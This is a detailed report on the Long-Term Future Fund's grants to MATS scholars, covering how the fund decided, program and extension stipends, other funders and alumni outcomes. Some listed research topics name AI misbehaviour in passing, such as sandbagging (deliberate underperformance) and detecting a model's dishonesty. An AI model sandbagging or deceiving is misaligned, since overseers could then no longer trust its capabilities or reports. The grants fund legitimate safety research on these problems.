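# Long-Term Future Fund grants to MATS scholars and extension phases, 2022–2024

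## The fund, the program and the records of the grants

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) used donations to fund people working on global catastrophic risks, mostly those from advanced AI. Between 2022 and 2024, it helped pay to run the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), in which newcomers to AI safety research work under experienced mentors. It also gave scholars stipends to continue their projects at MATS and funded some of them to do independent research afterwards.

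The grants were modest, but MATS is large for its field. In early 2024 it took about 60 scholars per round and estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. It also favored scholars with outside funding when choosing who could stay for the extension phase, the months of further research that follow the main program. A scholar whom the LTFF turned down could therefore lose a place in the extension as well as the stipend.

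### How the fund made a grant

The LTFF was one of four funds at EA Funds, a grantmaking organization in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Anyone could donate, but Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that also funded MATS, supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022. By EA Funds' count, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million from 2017 until its managers closed it in August 2026. Most went to work on AI, but the fund also paid for rationality meetups and work on pandemics and forecasting.

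*April 2023*, the first of the fund's two payout reports for these years, names four permanent managers and five guests (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Several of the managers had other jobs in the field. People could apply at any time, and applications rose from about 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. The median wait for an answer was 29 days. The Long-Term Future Fund did not go back to fixed rounds with a deadline until the first quarter of 2025, when it did so as a trial.

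One manager took charge of each application and chose how to investigate it. In a reply under the first report, someone apparently speaking for the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that managers made an explicit rough estimate of a grant's value in 5–20% of cases. Other managers could object, and then the group voted. The second payout report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), describes a general lean toward funding when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, on the theory that one person's enthusiasm is a better guide to the occasional big success than everybody's mild approval.

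Caleb Parikh, the director of EA Funds, described the managers' rule of thumb for stipends in an appendix to the first report. The manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they planned to work, and took about 70% of that. If the applicant had asked for close to that amount, the manager granted the request. If not, the manager considered changing the amount, and was more willing to lower it than to raise it. For someone who could earn $120,000 a year, the rule gave about $84,000 a year, or $28,000 for four months. The fund's chair and Parikh then reviewed the figure.

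The 30% discount was a compromise. Good researchers would go into industry if the fund paid much less, but it might attract people who wanted a salary without a supervisor if it matched industry pay. The effective discount was larger than 30%, because self-employed people cover their own health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Oliver Habryka, another manager, estimated that they need 20–40% more than employees as a result.

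Grantees could ask the fund to publish a grant without their name or to leave it out of the public reports. The option existed for sensitive personal reasons and for research that might be dangerous to publicize. Linchuan Zhang, the main author of the second report, had come to like it less and suspected that some people now used it because having a public funder can be annoying. At least one other manager disagreed.

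### How MATS works

Established researchers put themselves forward as MATS mentors, the MATS leadership chooses among them, and each mentor then screens the applicants for their own projects. In the winter 2023–24 round, 429 people applied and 63 got in, with acceptance rates ranging from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor. MATS did not have enough money that winter to admit as many scholars as the mentors wanted, so it rationed places among the mentors.

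The main program is held in Berkeley. It ran for about ten weeks in early 2024, up from eight the summer before. Scholars meet their mentor at least once a week, submit a written research plan halfway through and give a ten-minute talk at the end. MATS provides offices and housing and reimburses travel and computing costs, but it does not pay the scholars. For the 2023–24 round, a separate organization, AI Safety Support, offered them a stipend of $4,800 a month. Because scholars had this other source of income during the main program, the LTFF's grants to individual scholars mostly start when it ends.

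Scholars explain in their research plans which danger from AI their project addresses and how the work would reduce it, which is roughly what a funder wants to know. Many reused parts of their plans in applications to the LTFF. Thomas Larsen, one of the fund's managers, also gave a workshop at MATS on how the fund made its decisions.

Scholars who want to continue apply for the extension phase. MATS considers the mentor's endorsement, the grade on the research plan and whether the scholar has secured independent funding, typically from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. It treats that funding as an outside evaluation of the research. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 scholars who applied in 2024, and two cases were still pending when it published its account. A little over half of the 36 worked from London. Extension scholars kept their mentors but saw less of them, and MATS expected them to turn their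 projects into publications.

MATS numbers its rounds, using ".0" for a main program and ".1" for the extension that follows. The dates of the earliest rounds below are approximate, and the sizes come from MATS's account of the 2023–24 program.

- 1.0: before the summer of 2022
- 2.0: summer 2022
- 3.0: winter 2022–23
- 3.1: spring 2023
- 4.0: summer 2023
- 4.1: autumn 2023
- 5.0: January 8 to March 15, 2024, 63 scholars
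- 5.1: April 1 to July 19, 2024, 36 scholars

### Three kinds of grant

A program grant funds the organizers to run MATS. The clearest example is the $316,000 the LTFF awarded in June 2022 for an eight-week program pairing scholars with mentors.

An extension stipend is money for one scholar to live on and do research during the extension phase. In a typical grant, the fund awarded Arjun Panickssery $34,100 in March 2024 for four months of extension work on whether language models can recognize their own writing and what that would mean for safety.

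An alumni research grant funds a former scholar to do independent research or start an organization outside the extension phase. In January 2024, Chris Mathwin received $28,325 for six months of work on the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. According to the grant's stated purpose, this work comes after extension 4.1.

The fund did not sort its own grants this way, and some are hard to classify. In April 2024 Danielle Ensign received $60,000 for six months of research "as part of the MATS extension program". Extension 5.1 lasted only about three and a half months, so the stipend must have run well past it. It still makes most sense as an extension stipend, because the work began in the extension and the grantee described it as part of the extension. The extra months are there because the fund usually paid for round periods.

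A grant is harder to classify when its description mentions a scholar "continuing" a MATS project but omits the phase. For example, Jonathan Ng received $32,650 in May 2023 to continue a project for six months. Extension stipends usually cover three or four months, so length is the best clue in such cases, but a weak one. A few grants came too early to fit any of the three kinds. Viktoria Malyasova, for instance, received $4,400 in July 2022 to study before the program started.

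### The two payout reports

The fund's payout reports each list grants in a table and explain a few of them at more length. Two of the reports cover most of the period. In the table below, "desk rejection" means that the fund refused an application without fully evaluating it.

| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
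| Money recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Money paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Accepted, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Grantees left out at their own request | 52 ($1.41 million) | 13 ($0.53 million) |

Together the reports cover 468 grants worth about $17.5 million, roughly half of everything the fund gave out in its nine years. Monthly spending fell from about $760,000 over the 16 months of the first report to about $490,000 over the 11 months of the second. The average grant hardly changed, at $37,000 and then $38,000, and the fund spent less because it rejected applications more often.

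The acceptance rate fell because the fund had less money and raised its bar, not because it received many more applications. The second report's rate is based on 825 applications in 11 months, or 75 a month, which is close to the 2022 figure. Neither acceptance rate is specific to people from MATS, who may have done better or worse than the average applicant.

There appears to be no payout report for the rest of 2024, though the second report runs slightly past its stated end. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues posted a version on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, with a full grant table that includes eleven grants from April 2024. Three of those, including Ensign's, are for the MATS extension. The main public source for later grants is EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from all four funds between 2017 and 2025. Users can sort it by fund, date,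 amount and grantee, but not by the training program a grantee came from.

### What the records leave out

Grantees who asked the fund to leave them out of its public records received roughly a tenth of the money in each period, and nobody outside the fund can tell how many of them came from MATS. Anonymous grants are less of a problem because their purpose is still public. For example, an entry from September 2022 lists $48,000 for an unnamed MATS scholar to continue work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). Readers can include this grant in a count of grants to MATS scholars, but they cannot look up its results without the scholar's name.

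The grant descriptions leave a larger gap. Applicants wrote most of them and managers only occasionally adjusted them, so MATS generally appears only if the applicant mentioned it. In April 2024 Oscar Balcells received $40,356 for four months of research on how chatbots refuse requests. The date and length fit a MATS 5.1 stipend, but the description does not mention MATS. The stated purpose of Hannah Erlebach's four-month grant of March 2024 breaks off mid-phrase. A MATS total based on searching the tables for "MATS" is therefore likely to be too low.

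For most scholars, the only record is a line like these. The second report has longer write-ups of only seven grants, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these are probably unrepresentative. EA Funds' copy of the report omits one of the seven write-ups, which is about a Stanford master's student whom the managers had compared with MATS graduates.

Some of the figures also conflict. Bergal and colleagues give the total as $12.6 million at the top of the first report and $12.16 million a few lines down. They list one grant, for work on the regulation of prediction markets, at $71,000 in the write-up and $138,000 in the table, and another, for a research retreat, at $54,543 and $72,000 respectively. Neither grant is related to MATS, but there is no reason to think the MATS entries were checked more carefully. Adding the two reports together could also count a grant twice. The first describes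 a $98,000 grant to Jeffrey Ladish, approved but not yet paid, and the second lists the same sum for Ladish's organization, Palisade Research.

The records of one MATS grant differ in both amount and date. Zhang and colleagues list $35,923 for Hoagy Cunningham in October 2023, to draft a paper by the end of the "SERI MATS phase" and to support later research. (SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, to which MATS then belonged.) A copy of the grants database lists the same stipend as $35,300 in July 2023. The labels may explain the different dates. The second report's table has an "award date" for each grant, the database a "funding date", and the first report's table a "decision date". The difference in amount is trivial, at less than 2%, but the three-month gap is a bigger problem because July 2023 falls in the 4.0 main program and October in the 4.1 extension. Anyone sorting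 the grants by date alone would assign this one to a different phase depending on the record they used.

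## Grants for running the program, and the larger funders that took over

The LTFF helped fund MATS's operations only in the program's early days. It made three program grants between February and June 2022, totaling $346,600, and neither payout report lists another. Open Philanthropy began funding the program before the LTFF did, and by mid-2024 it had awarded about $15.6 million.

### The three program grants

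Bergal and colleagues list the first grant as $3,600 to Oliver Zhang (not the fund manager Linchuan Zhang) for "running an alignment theory mentorship program with Evan Hubinger". The description does not name MATS but almost certainly refers to it. In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative was already running a trial of MATS, under that name, with Hubinger as the only mentor. Participants spent six weeks, at ten paid hours a week, reading alignment research and rewriting an earlier post to make it clearer and fuller. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research. The ARM Fund, an offshoot of the LTFF that funds only AI safety, names Zhang and Victor Warlop as having run one round of MATS before the LTFF paid for the second. The $3,600 therefore went to a program that already existed. It was too little to pay for a whole round; Open Philanthropy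 had given $195,000 for one.

The second grant, $316,000 in June 2022, went toward the summer round (2.0). Warlop was the named recipient. Scholars worked in a shared office under seven mentors, including Hubinger, Beth Barnes and John Wentworth.

In the same month the LTFF awarded Warlop another $27,000 for managing 1.0 and 2.0. It labeled this grant retroactive, but 2.0 can barely have started by June, so some of the money probably paid for work not yet done.

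### Parikh's case for the $316,000

Asya Bergal, then the fund's chair, evaluated the $316,000 grant, but Caleb Parikh wrote the public explanation about a year later. By then MATS had grown to 15 mentors, so Parikh was defending a decision that already looked good.

Parikh argued that when MATS began, there were very few openings for junior people to try alignment research, and many of those were informal arrangements that came from cold-emailing a researcher or meeting one at a conference. MATS gave newcomers a program to apply to. Parikh believed that it had substantially increased the number of mentored places, and added that it usually had many more qualified applicants than it could take and that the vast majority of participants reported a good experience.

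The surplus of applicants is decent evidence that the field had too few places. The good reviews are weaker evidence, since people can enjoy a program without producing useful research. The argument depends most on whether the program added places, because some mentors would have taken on students anyway, and Parikh gives no figures on this. Later testimony from Neel Nanda, who became a MATS mentor, supports the claim. He wrote on the crowdfunding site Manifund that he had mentored many more people through MATS than he could have alone.

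Parikh was also puzzled that research organizations did not run larger internship programs of their own. The best guess was that MATS did the job better than an organization running a small program for the first time would, particularly in looking after participants. For example, MATS often found them housing and put a lot of work into the community around the program.

The drawback was that MATS offered fewer natural routes into a job with a manager, because scholars had no employer who could keep them on if they did well, as interns do. Parikh noted that many scholars had gone on to LTFF grants for independent projects or had continued under the same mentor. That helped the scholars, but it also meant that after helping to pay for a round of MATS, the LTFF would receive new stipend applications from its scholars.

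### Open Philanthropy's grants

Good Ventures, a private foundation, largely funds the grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* records the first money for MATS and lists three grants totaling $195,000. Open Philanthropy dates this support to November 2021, three months before the LTFF's $3,600.

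MATS was not yet an independent organization, so the money went through other organizations. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that supports academic research groups, was its fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and held money for MATS. AI Safety Support received the rest, and judging by the amounts, much of its share was probably for scholars' stipends. Its grant for the winter 2023–24 round comes to about $11,600 for each of the 63 scholars, or roughly ten weeks at the $4,800 a month they received.

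Open Philanthropy made two separate awards in 2024 for MATS rounds 6.0 and 7.0, totaling $5,763,638. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records the May award, to AI Safety Support, and *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records the June award, to MATS Research. MATS's *Financial Transparency*, which lists donations since the program became independent, shows $3,000,000 received in June 2024 and $382,029 in November. These add up exactly to the June award, and the May award is not on the list, so the two entries are not duplicates.

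The table below covers grants for the main program but not for the extensions in London, which Open Philanthropy (2022) funded separately. The date of the larger grant for the third round comes from Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars* (2022).

| Award date | Amount | Recipient | Round | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | First | Good Ventures |
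| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | BERI | Fourth | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | BERI | Fifth | Open Philanthropy |
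| November 2023 | $732,631 | AI Safety Support | Fifth | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2024 | $2,381,609 | AI Safety Support | Sixth and seventh | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | MATS Research | Sixth and seventh | Open Philanthropy |

Support was about $3.6 million for the third round, $1.7 million for the fourth and $3.4 million for the fifth.

The sums grew again in 2025. In May, Open Philanthropy reportedly awarded MATS $23,648,000 over two years. The largest payment on MATS's list, $11,823,980 in July, is $20 less than half that amount. The list shows about $20.0 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025, or 96% of the year's cash donations.

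### Other donors

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes grant rounds, mostly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its table for the second half of 2023 lists three sums for MATS: $885,000, $297,818 and $48,000. The $885,000 was a "speculation grant", made before the round's evaluators had finished, and it replaced their two smaller recommendations (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). MATS was therefore due $885,000, not the combined $1.23 million. The grant was still more than two and a half times what the LTFF ever gave for the program. MATS lists a further $289,000 from the same fund in July 2025.

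Smaller donors gave through Manifund, where Ryan Kidd, a MATS director, posted updates on how the money was spent. Their donations paid for 8.5 extra scholars in winter 2023–24 at $22,400 each, or about $190,000, and later updates gave a total of about 11 scholars. By mid-2025 the MATS page had raised about $290,000, according to Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, which lists projects tagged with the fund's name. The tag does not mean that the LTFF supplied the money.

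The $22,400 is the cost of adding one more scholar to a round that is going ahead anyway. Kidd put the full cost at about $35,000 per scholar, excluding staff time. At $22,400 each, the LTFF's $316,000 would have paid for about 14 extra places, though costs in 2022 may have been different.

Other donors on MATS's list include the Foresight Institute, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Founders Pledge, which gave $584,000 in December 2024. AI companies have also given computing credits and free access to their models, including an estimated $120,000 worth from OpenAI in March 2026. The list includes no donations from the LTFF.

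MATS has kept looking for other donors. While raising money for 2026, Kidd described the program as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but wanted to expand it. The plan was to increase each of the two existing rounds from 100 to 120 fellows (as scholars are now called), add a third round in the autumn and start a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. By then each additional fellow cost $40,800.

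### How separate the two funders were

The LTFF was an early but smaller funder that stopped contributing, so larger funders "took over" from it only in a loose sense. Open Philanthropy funded the program first, and it gave more than three times as much as the LTFF for the second round, the round that received the LTFF's largest contribution. From January 2022 to March 2024, the period of the two payout reports, Open Philanthropy's grants in the table total about $9.6 million, 28 times the LTFF's program grants.

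According to the final figures, the LTFF supplied about a quarter of the money that it and Open Philanthropy gave for the summer 2022 round. Its share may have been somewhat larger when the round began, because Open Philanthropy updated its April 2022 figure in January 2023, and the update may have been an increase.

The two funders were also closely connected. If Open Philanthropy's 45% share of the LTFF's money in 2022 applied evenly to every grant, about $142,000 of the $316,000 came from Open Philanthropy. Bergal, who evaluated the grant, was working for both organizations at the time. Other LTFF managers could object to a grant, but the LTFF's approval is weak evidence that a second, independent funder had reached the same conclusion about MATS.

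In 2023, EA Funds and Open Philanthropy decided to separate. They wanted funders to have a wider range of views, and small and medium-sized projects to depend less on one source of money. They also hoped people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy. Bergal planned to step down as chair by the end of October, and EA Funds said it was unlikely to let an Open Philanthropy employee chair one of its funds again. Zhang and colleagues date the separation to August 2023.

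Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant to the LTFF with a temporary match. For six months, it would add $2 for every $1 that other donors gave, up to $3.5 million. The match was meant to give the fund more of Open Philanthropy's money only if other people thought it worth supporting. It excluded very large donors, because the LTFF might otherwise have replaced one dominant funder with another.

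The LTFF needed the matching funds. Bergal and colleagues report that it had $992,870 in reserve in early July 2023 and had been spending about $1 million a month that spring. It expected donors to give about $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000, still far less than it had been spending. Donors gave more than expected and used up the whole match by late December.

Donors had to give $1.75 million to reach the limit, so the arrangement brought in $5.25 million. Open Philanthropy gave $3.5 million of that, or two-thirds, a higher share than its 45% in 2022. Its contribution equals about 65% of what the LTFF paid out in the eleven months of the second report. In the short run, the separation made the LTFF more independent in its management but not in its finances. The change in management still mattered to MATS, which relied on both funders' judgments of its scholars, because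 two judgments are more useful if the funders do not share staff.

The LTFF does not seem to have explained why it made no more program grants. Its funding bar rose at the end of 2022, which may have been a reason. Open Philanthropy had also awarded about $3.6 million for the third round by then, so another few hundred thousand dollars would have made less difference. Or MATS may never have asked again.

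### MATS in the fund's own tables

The LTFF kept supporting people from MATS after it stopped paying for the program. The tally below uses the grant tables in the first report and in the version of the second report that Zhang posted on the EA Forum. It counts a grant to an individual or team if the grant's stated purpose names MATS. It also counts all three program grants, including the $3,600 one that does not name MATS.

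| | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Program grants | 3 ($346,600) | None |
| Grants to individuals and teams | 8 ($465,880) | 16 ($476,726) |
| Total | 11 ($812,480) | 16 ($476,726) |

The number of grants to individuals and teams doubled while the total amount hardly changed, so the average grant fell from about $58,000 to $30,000. The drop is partly due to the first report including $167,480 for a team of four.

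The LTFF was spending less overall by then, so these grants took up more of its budget. They made up 3.8% of the money paid in the first period and 8.9% in the second. The second figure is too high if the official total leaves out April 2024, since three of the 16 grants date from that month. Without those three, the share still rose to 6.9% (13 grants worth $371,193).

Two borderline grants paid for study before the program. The first column includes Viktoria Malyasova's $4,400, but the second column excludes Codruta Lugoj's $7,537, from September 2023, because MATS was only one of two next steps Lugoj hoped for. Treating both grants the same way would change either total by less than 2%.

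All these figures are minimums. The largest known omission is a $195,000 grant in March 2023 for Leap Laboratories, a new interpretability research organization. The grant's stated purpose does not mention MATS, but Matthew Gray, the manager who evaluated it, was excited about it mainly because of research that Leap's founder, Jessica Rumbelow, had done at MATS. Including it would raise the first report's total for individuals and teams by more than 40%, to $660,880.

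## Stipends for the extension phase, in London and elsewhere

Most of the money the LTFF gave to people from MATS during the second report's period went to extension stipends, which make up ten of the 16 grants in the earlier tally and $318,257 of the $476,726. The first report lists only two such stipends, worth $56,000.

The stipends gave scholars time to finish research they had begun in Berkeley, where ten weeks is usually enough to choose a question and get some early results, but not to write a paper. Almost all the 5.1 scholars who gave MATS feedback had stayed on because their research was only just gaining momentum. The extension began on April 1, 2024, about seven weeks before the May 22 deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

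### How scholars got into extension 5.1

Admission depended on a mentor's endorsement, outside funding and a research plan, which MATS alumni and outside contractors graded.

The funding criterion suited MATS, which did not have to pay the stipends itself. But the LTFF's judgment was not fully independent of MATS's, because the fund often saw the same research plans and some applicants relied on references from MATS mentors. For example, Bergal and colleagues report that Thomas Larsen became much more excited about a four-person MATS team after strong references, including one from the mentor John Wentworth.

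The LTFF's decisions depended on when people applied as well as on the quality of their research. The fund's bar peaked around September 2023, when it was short of money, and was back to roughly its early 2023 level by the time of the second report. Someone who applied for extension 4.1 in autumn 2023 therefore probably faced a higher bar than someone who applied with an equally good project in spring 2024.

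A scholar's research topic also affected their chance of funding. Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF had become stricter about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model. Other funders and employers now supported this work, and the LTFF wanted to encourage other kinds of safety research. The change was mild to moderate and may well have been sensible for a fund, but it made good interpretability projects somewhat less likely to be funded, and MATS treated funding as evidence about individual scholars.

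Delays were another risk. In mid-2023 the LTFF put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that had cleared its bar. In the comments under the first report, one person described applying in late April and emailing twice over the next four months without a reply. Someone replying for the fund apologized for missing the emails. Nothing suggests that this applicant came from MATS, but four months is the length of an entire extension. Extension 5.1 began only about two weeks after the 5.0 main program ended. Three of the seven LTFF stipends for 5.1 have an April award date, though MATS did let scholars start late.

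The LTFF's decisions may have affected fewer people than the admission criteria suggest. The seven stipends cover 19% of the 36 scholars MATS admitted. Including Oscar Balcells and Hannah Erlebach, whose grants fit the extension but do not mention it, would bring the share to 25%. The other 27 scholars either had different funding or received LTFF money that the report does not identify. Some may have received grants after April 2024, a period the report does not cover.

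### Why many scholars went to London

The extension was traditionally based in London. MATS reports that 45% of the 36 scholars in 5.1 (about 16 people) worked from the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety researchers, 11% (four) from FAR Labs in Berkeley and 45% (about 16) remotely. MATS had earlier put the London share at a little over half, so a few scholars may have changed their plans.

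Visas were one reason to choose London for a four-month extension. A foreign researcher can get a visa to do independent research in Britain for up to six months, whereas the United States typically limits visits to three months at a time. Some mentors also lived in Britain or nearby time zones, and scholars who moved to London could stay with others from their cohort in the largest AI safety community outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

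LISA hosted talks by outside organizations, and MATS arranged a visit to Google DeepMind's London offices. With mentors less available, MATS relied more on research managers, who met with scholars weekly and helped them plan projects and write papers. It had two full-time research managers in London for MATS 5.1.

Some scholars signed up for a desk but didn't use it. In London, 58% of scholars worked from LISA regularly, 25% less often and 17% rarely or never. These percentages would fit a sample of only 12 people. Remote scholars mostly cited visas or personal reasons for staying away. Even some who lived in the United States preferred to work from home rather than in Berkeley. Working so independently left some scholars feeling isolated, and they missed the collaborative atmosphere of the main program.

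### Who paid for what

The LTFF's stipends supported individual scholars, while other grants paid for the offices and staff. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy gave $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, for office space and operations. *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* describes the grant as funding a London extension for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. In April 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture another $245,000 for the third cohort's extension, according to *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*.

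The two grants total $702,380, nearly twice the total for the 12 extension stipends in the LTFF's two reports. Open Philanthropy was also one of the two usual sources of scholars' own funding, so it contributed more than that to the extensions overall.

LISA later provided the London office. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI London coworking space* lists £640,000 (about $821,000) for the space over two years. LISA serves AI safety professionals in general, so only part of this money supported MATS scholars.

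The Survival and Flourishing Fund made a grant to MATS London Ltd. The company's name suggests a connection with the extension but does not show how much of the money went to London rather than the main program.

Scholars paid some of the office costs themselves. LISA invoiced each of them separately, and MATS found that this created extra administrative work for everyone. Scholars presumably paid these invoices from their grants, in which case part of an LTFF "stipend" could go to an office that Open Philanthropy was already subsidizing.

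### The stipends

The table below lists the 12 grants from the two payout reports that mention MATS and appear to be extension stipends. The descriptions for Shashwat Goel, Hoagy Cunningham and Yoav Tzfati do not use the word "extension", but their dates and purposes fit. Monthly rates are rounded to the nearest $100.

| Scholar | Award date | Amount | Months | Per month | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
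| Matt MacDermott | March 2023 | $24,000 | 3 | $8,000 | Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) |
| Quentin Feuillade--Montixi | April 2023 | $32,000 | 4 | $8,000 | Cyborgism (people using language models to extend their own thinking), in London |
| Shashwat Goel | September 2023 | $12,000 | 3 | $4,000 | Removing dangerous knowledge from models |
| Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | October 2023 | $27,892 | 3 | $9,300 | Extracting concepts from inside models |
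| Hoagy Cunningham | October 2023 | $35,923 | Not stated | – | Sparse coding, a way to find interpretable features in models |
| Arjun Panickssery | March 2024 | $34,100 | 4 | $8,500 | Whether models recognize their own writing |
| Aidan Ewart | March 2024 | $23,159 | 4 | $5,800 | Adversarial training on a model's internal activity |
| Yoav Tzfati | March 2024 | $62,150 | 4 | $15,500 | Testing debate as a way to supervise AI |
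| Garrett Baker | March 2024 | $17,500 | 3 | $5,800 | How values develop during training |
| Teunis van der Weij | April 2024 | $30,458 | 4 | $7,600 | Personas and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) |
| Abhay Sheshadri | April 2024 | $15,075 | 4 | $3,800 | Preventing misuse and removing knowledge from models |
| Danielle Ensign | April 2024 | $60,000 | 6 | $10,000 | Interpretability of Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model design |

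The median of the 11 known rates is $8,000 a month, compared with the $4,800 that scholars received during the 2023–24 main program. The main program also provided housing, so the real difference was smaller.

The highest rate is about four times the lowest. Some of the variation probably reflects experience, location and how much each person asked for. Some amounts may also include expenses as well as pay. The LTFF did not provide offices, health insurance or operational support, and Bergal and colleagues note that part of a grant was often meant for operational expenses. Van der Weij's grant, for instance, covers "4-month expenses" rather than a stipend. None of the 12 descriptions separates pay from computing or office costs. A grant to Yuxiao Li, for research with no stated connection to MATS, consisted of a $35,000 stipend and $10,000 for computing, so treating it all as pay would overstate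 the stipend by nearly 30%.

The LTFF also paid Baker at two different rates. In October 2022, Baker received $96,000 for 12 months of alignment research, or $8,000 a month. The extension grant paid about 27% less per month. The funding bar was higher by then, which may explain the drop, but Baker may also have asked for less.

Fund managers used the rule of paying about 70% of an industry salary mainly for new and unproven applicants, a group that would include many extension scholars. The LTFF did not publish the salaries it assumed, but dividing a stipend by 0.7 gives an estimate. Feuillade--Montixi's $8,000 a month comes to $96,000 a year. If all of that was pay and the manager applied the rule exactly, the assumed industry salary was about $137,000.

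Given Oliver Habryka's estimate of the extra costs of self-employment, $96,000 from a grant is worth about as much as a salary of $69,000 to $80,000, which is 50–58% of $137,000.

The same calculation gives an assumed salary of about $65,000 for Sheshadri and $266,000 for Tzfati. Both are possible, and Caleb Parikh thought that some grantees could earn over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. But the rule was only a starting point, and a stipend may look large just because the grant included other costs.

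Habryka was also reconsidering the level of stipends after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. Much lower stipends would help the LTFF cope with sudden losses of funding, but the fund would lose some talented people. Habryka had not decided when the first report came out.

### What the 5.1 scholars did next

MATS collected feedback from the 5.1 scholars twice. Sixteen, most of whom had worked at LISA, answered a survey near the end of the extension. Eighteen took part in a follow-up about five months after it ended. Half the cohort did not take part in the follow-up, and those who did may have been doing better than the rest.

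About 75% of scholars had published their extension research in some form, including papers, blog posts and code. Of the 18 people in the follow-up, 11 (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) were unemployed. Roughly equal numbers of scholars felt that their research had fallen short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

MATS gives conflicting figures for peer-reviewed papers. It states in its summary that conferences accepted 57% of the published work, which would mean that about 43% of scholars had a paper accepted, but later states that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because no whole number of people out of 18, or out of the full 36, comes to 57%. Eight papers from 14 scholars who published would give 57%, and 14 is close to 75% of 18.

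The job figures are also inconsistent. MATS says in one place that 6% of scholars worked at technical safety organizations, and in another that about 17% worked at "established orgs". The second category may be broader, but MATS does not explain the difference. It also dates the same follow-up to three months after the program in one place and five months after in another.

Many scholars had hoped for jobs at the companies building the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join one and succeeded, although one person took a technical job outside safety at one of them. Going into academia seems to have been easier, and 22% were doing PhDs. One scholar co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research.

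Another six people (33%) were doing independent research. Unless they had savings or another income, they would have needed further grants. Between 30% and 50% of those in the first survey had already mentioned worries about funding and stability.

MATS regarded the three scholars' unemployment as a partial failure to prepare them for life after the program. It planned to offer more career coaching, including backup plans for people whose first choice did not work out. It did not report results separately for scholars with LTFF stipends, so the survey cannot show whether the LTFF picked people who did better than the rest of the cohort.

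### Extension funding since 2024

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy gave AI Safety Support $709,567 for a further extension. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* describes the grant as support for up to 10 mentors and scholars to continue their research. That comes to at least about $71,000 per person, more than any of the LTFF's extension stipends. The comparison is rough because the grant has no stated length and may include staff and office costs.

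Scholars can no longer apply to the LTFF because the Transformative AI Fund has replaced it, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*. The new fund's main focus areas include technical AI safety, so extension scholars could plausibly apply there. Open Philanthropy probably covers most of the cost of extensions today, given its dominant share of donations to MATS in 2025.

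## Research grants to alumni, and how the fund judged them

Alumni research grants were usually longer and larger than extension stipends, and most recipients worked without an employer. The five main grants, all from the period covered by the first payout report, total $552,480.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Length | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicky Pochinkov | September 2022 | $50,000 | 6 months | Understand how machine learning models work internally |
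| Jeremy Gillen | October 2022 | $40,000 | 6 months | Make systems safe that plan ahead using a learned model of their surroundings |
| David Udell | October 2022 | $100,000 | 1 year | Explain other people's alignment research clearly and do theoretical work |
| Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos | March 2023 | $167,480 | 6 months | Detect dishonesty from a model's internal activity |
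| Jessica Rumbelow (Leap Laboratories) | March 2023 | $195,000 | 1 year | Build interpretability tools that work on any kind of model |

Udell worked with Team Shard, a group around the researcher Alexander Turner that studied how rewards during training shape a system's values. Of the five grants, only Rumbelow's was for founding an organization. At MATS, Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins had discovered odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made language models behave erratically. Bergal and colleagues report that Matthew Gray, who evaluated the grant, also liked interpretability research because it is easy for others to check and repeat.

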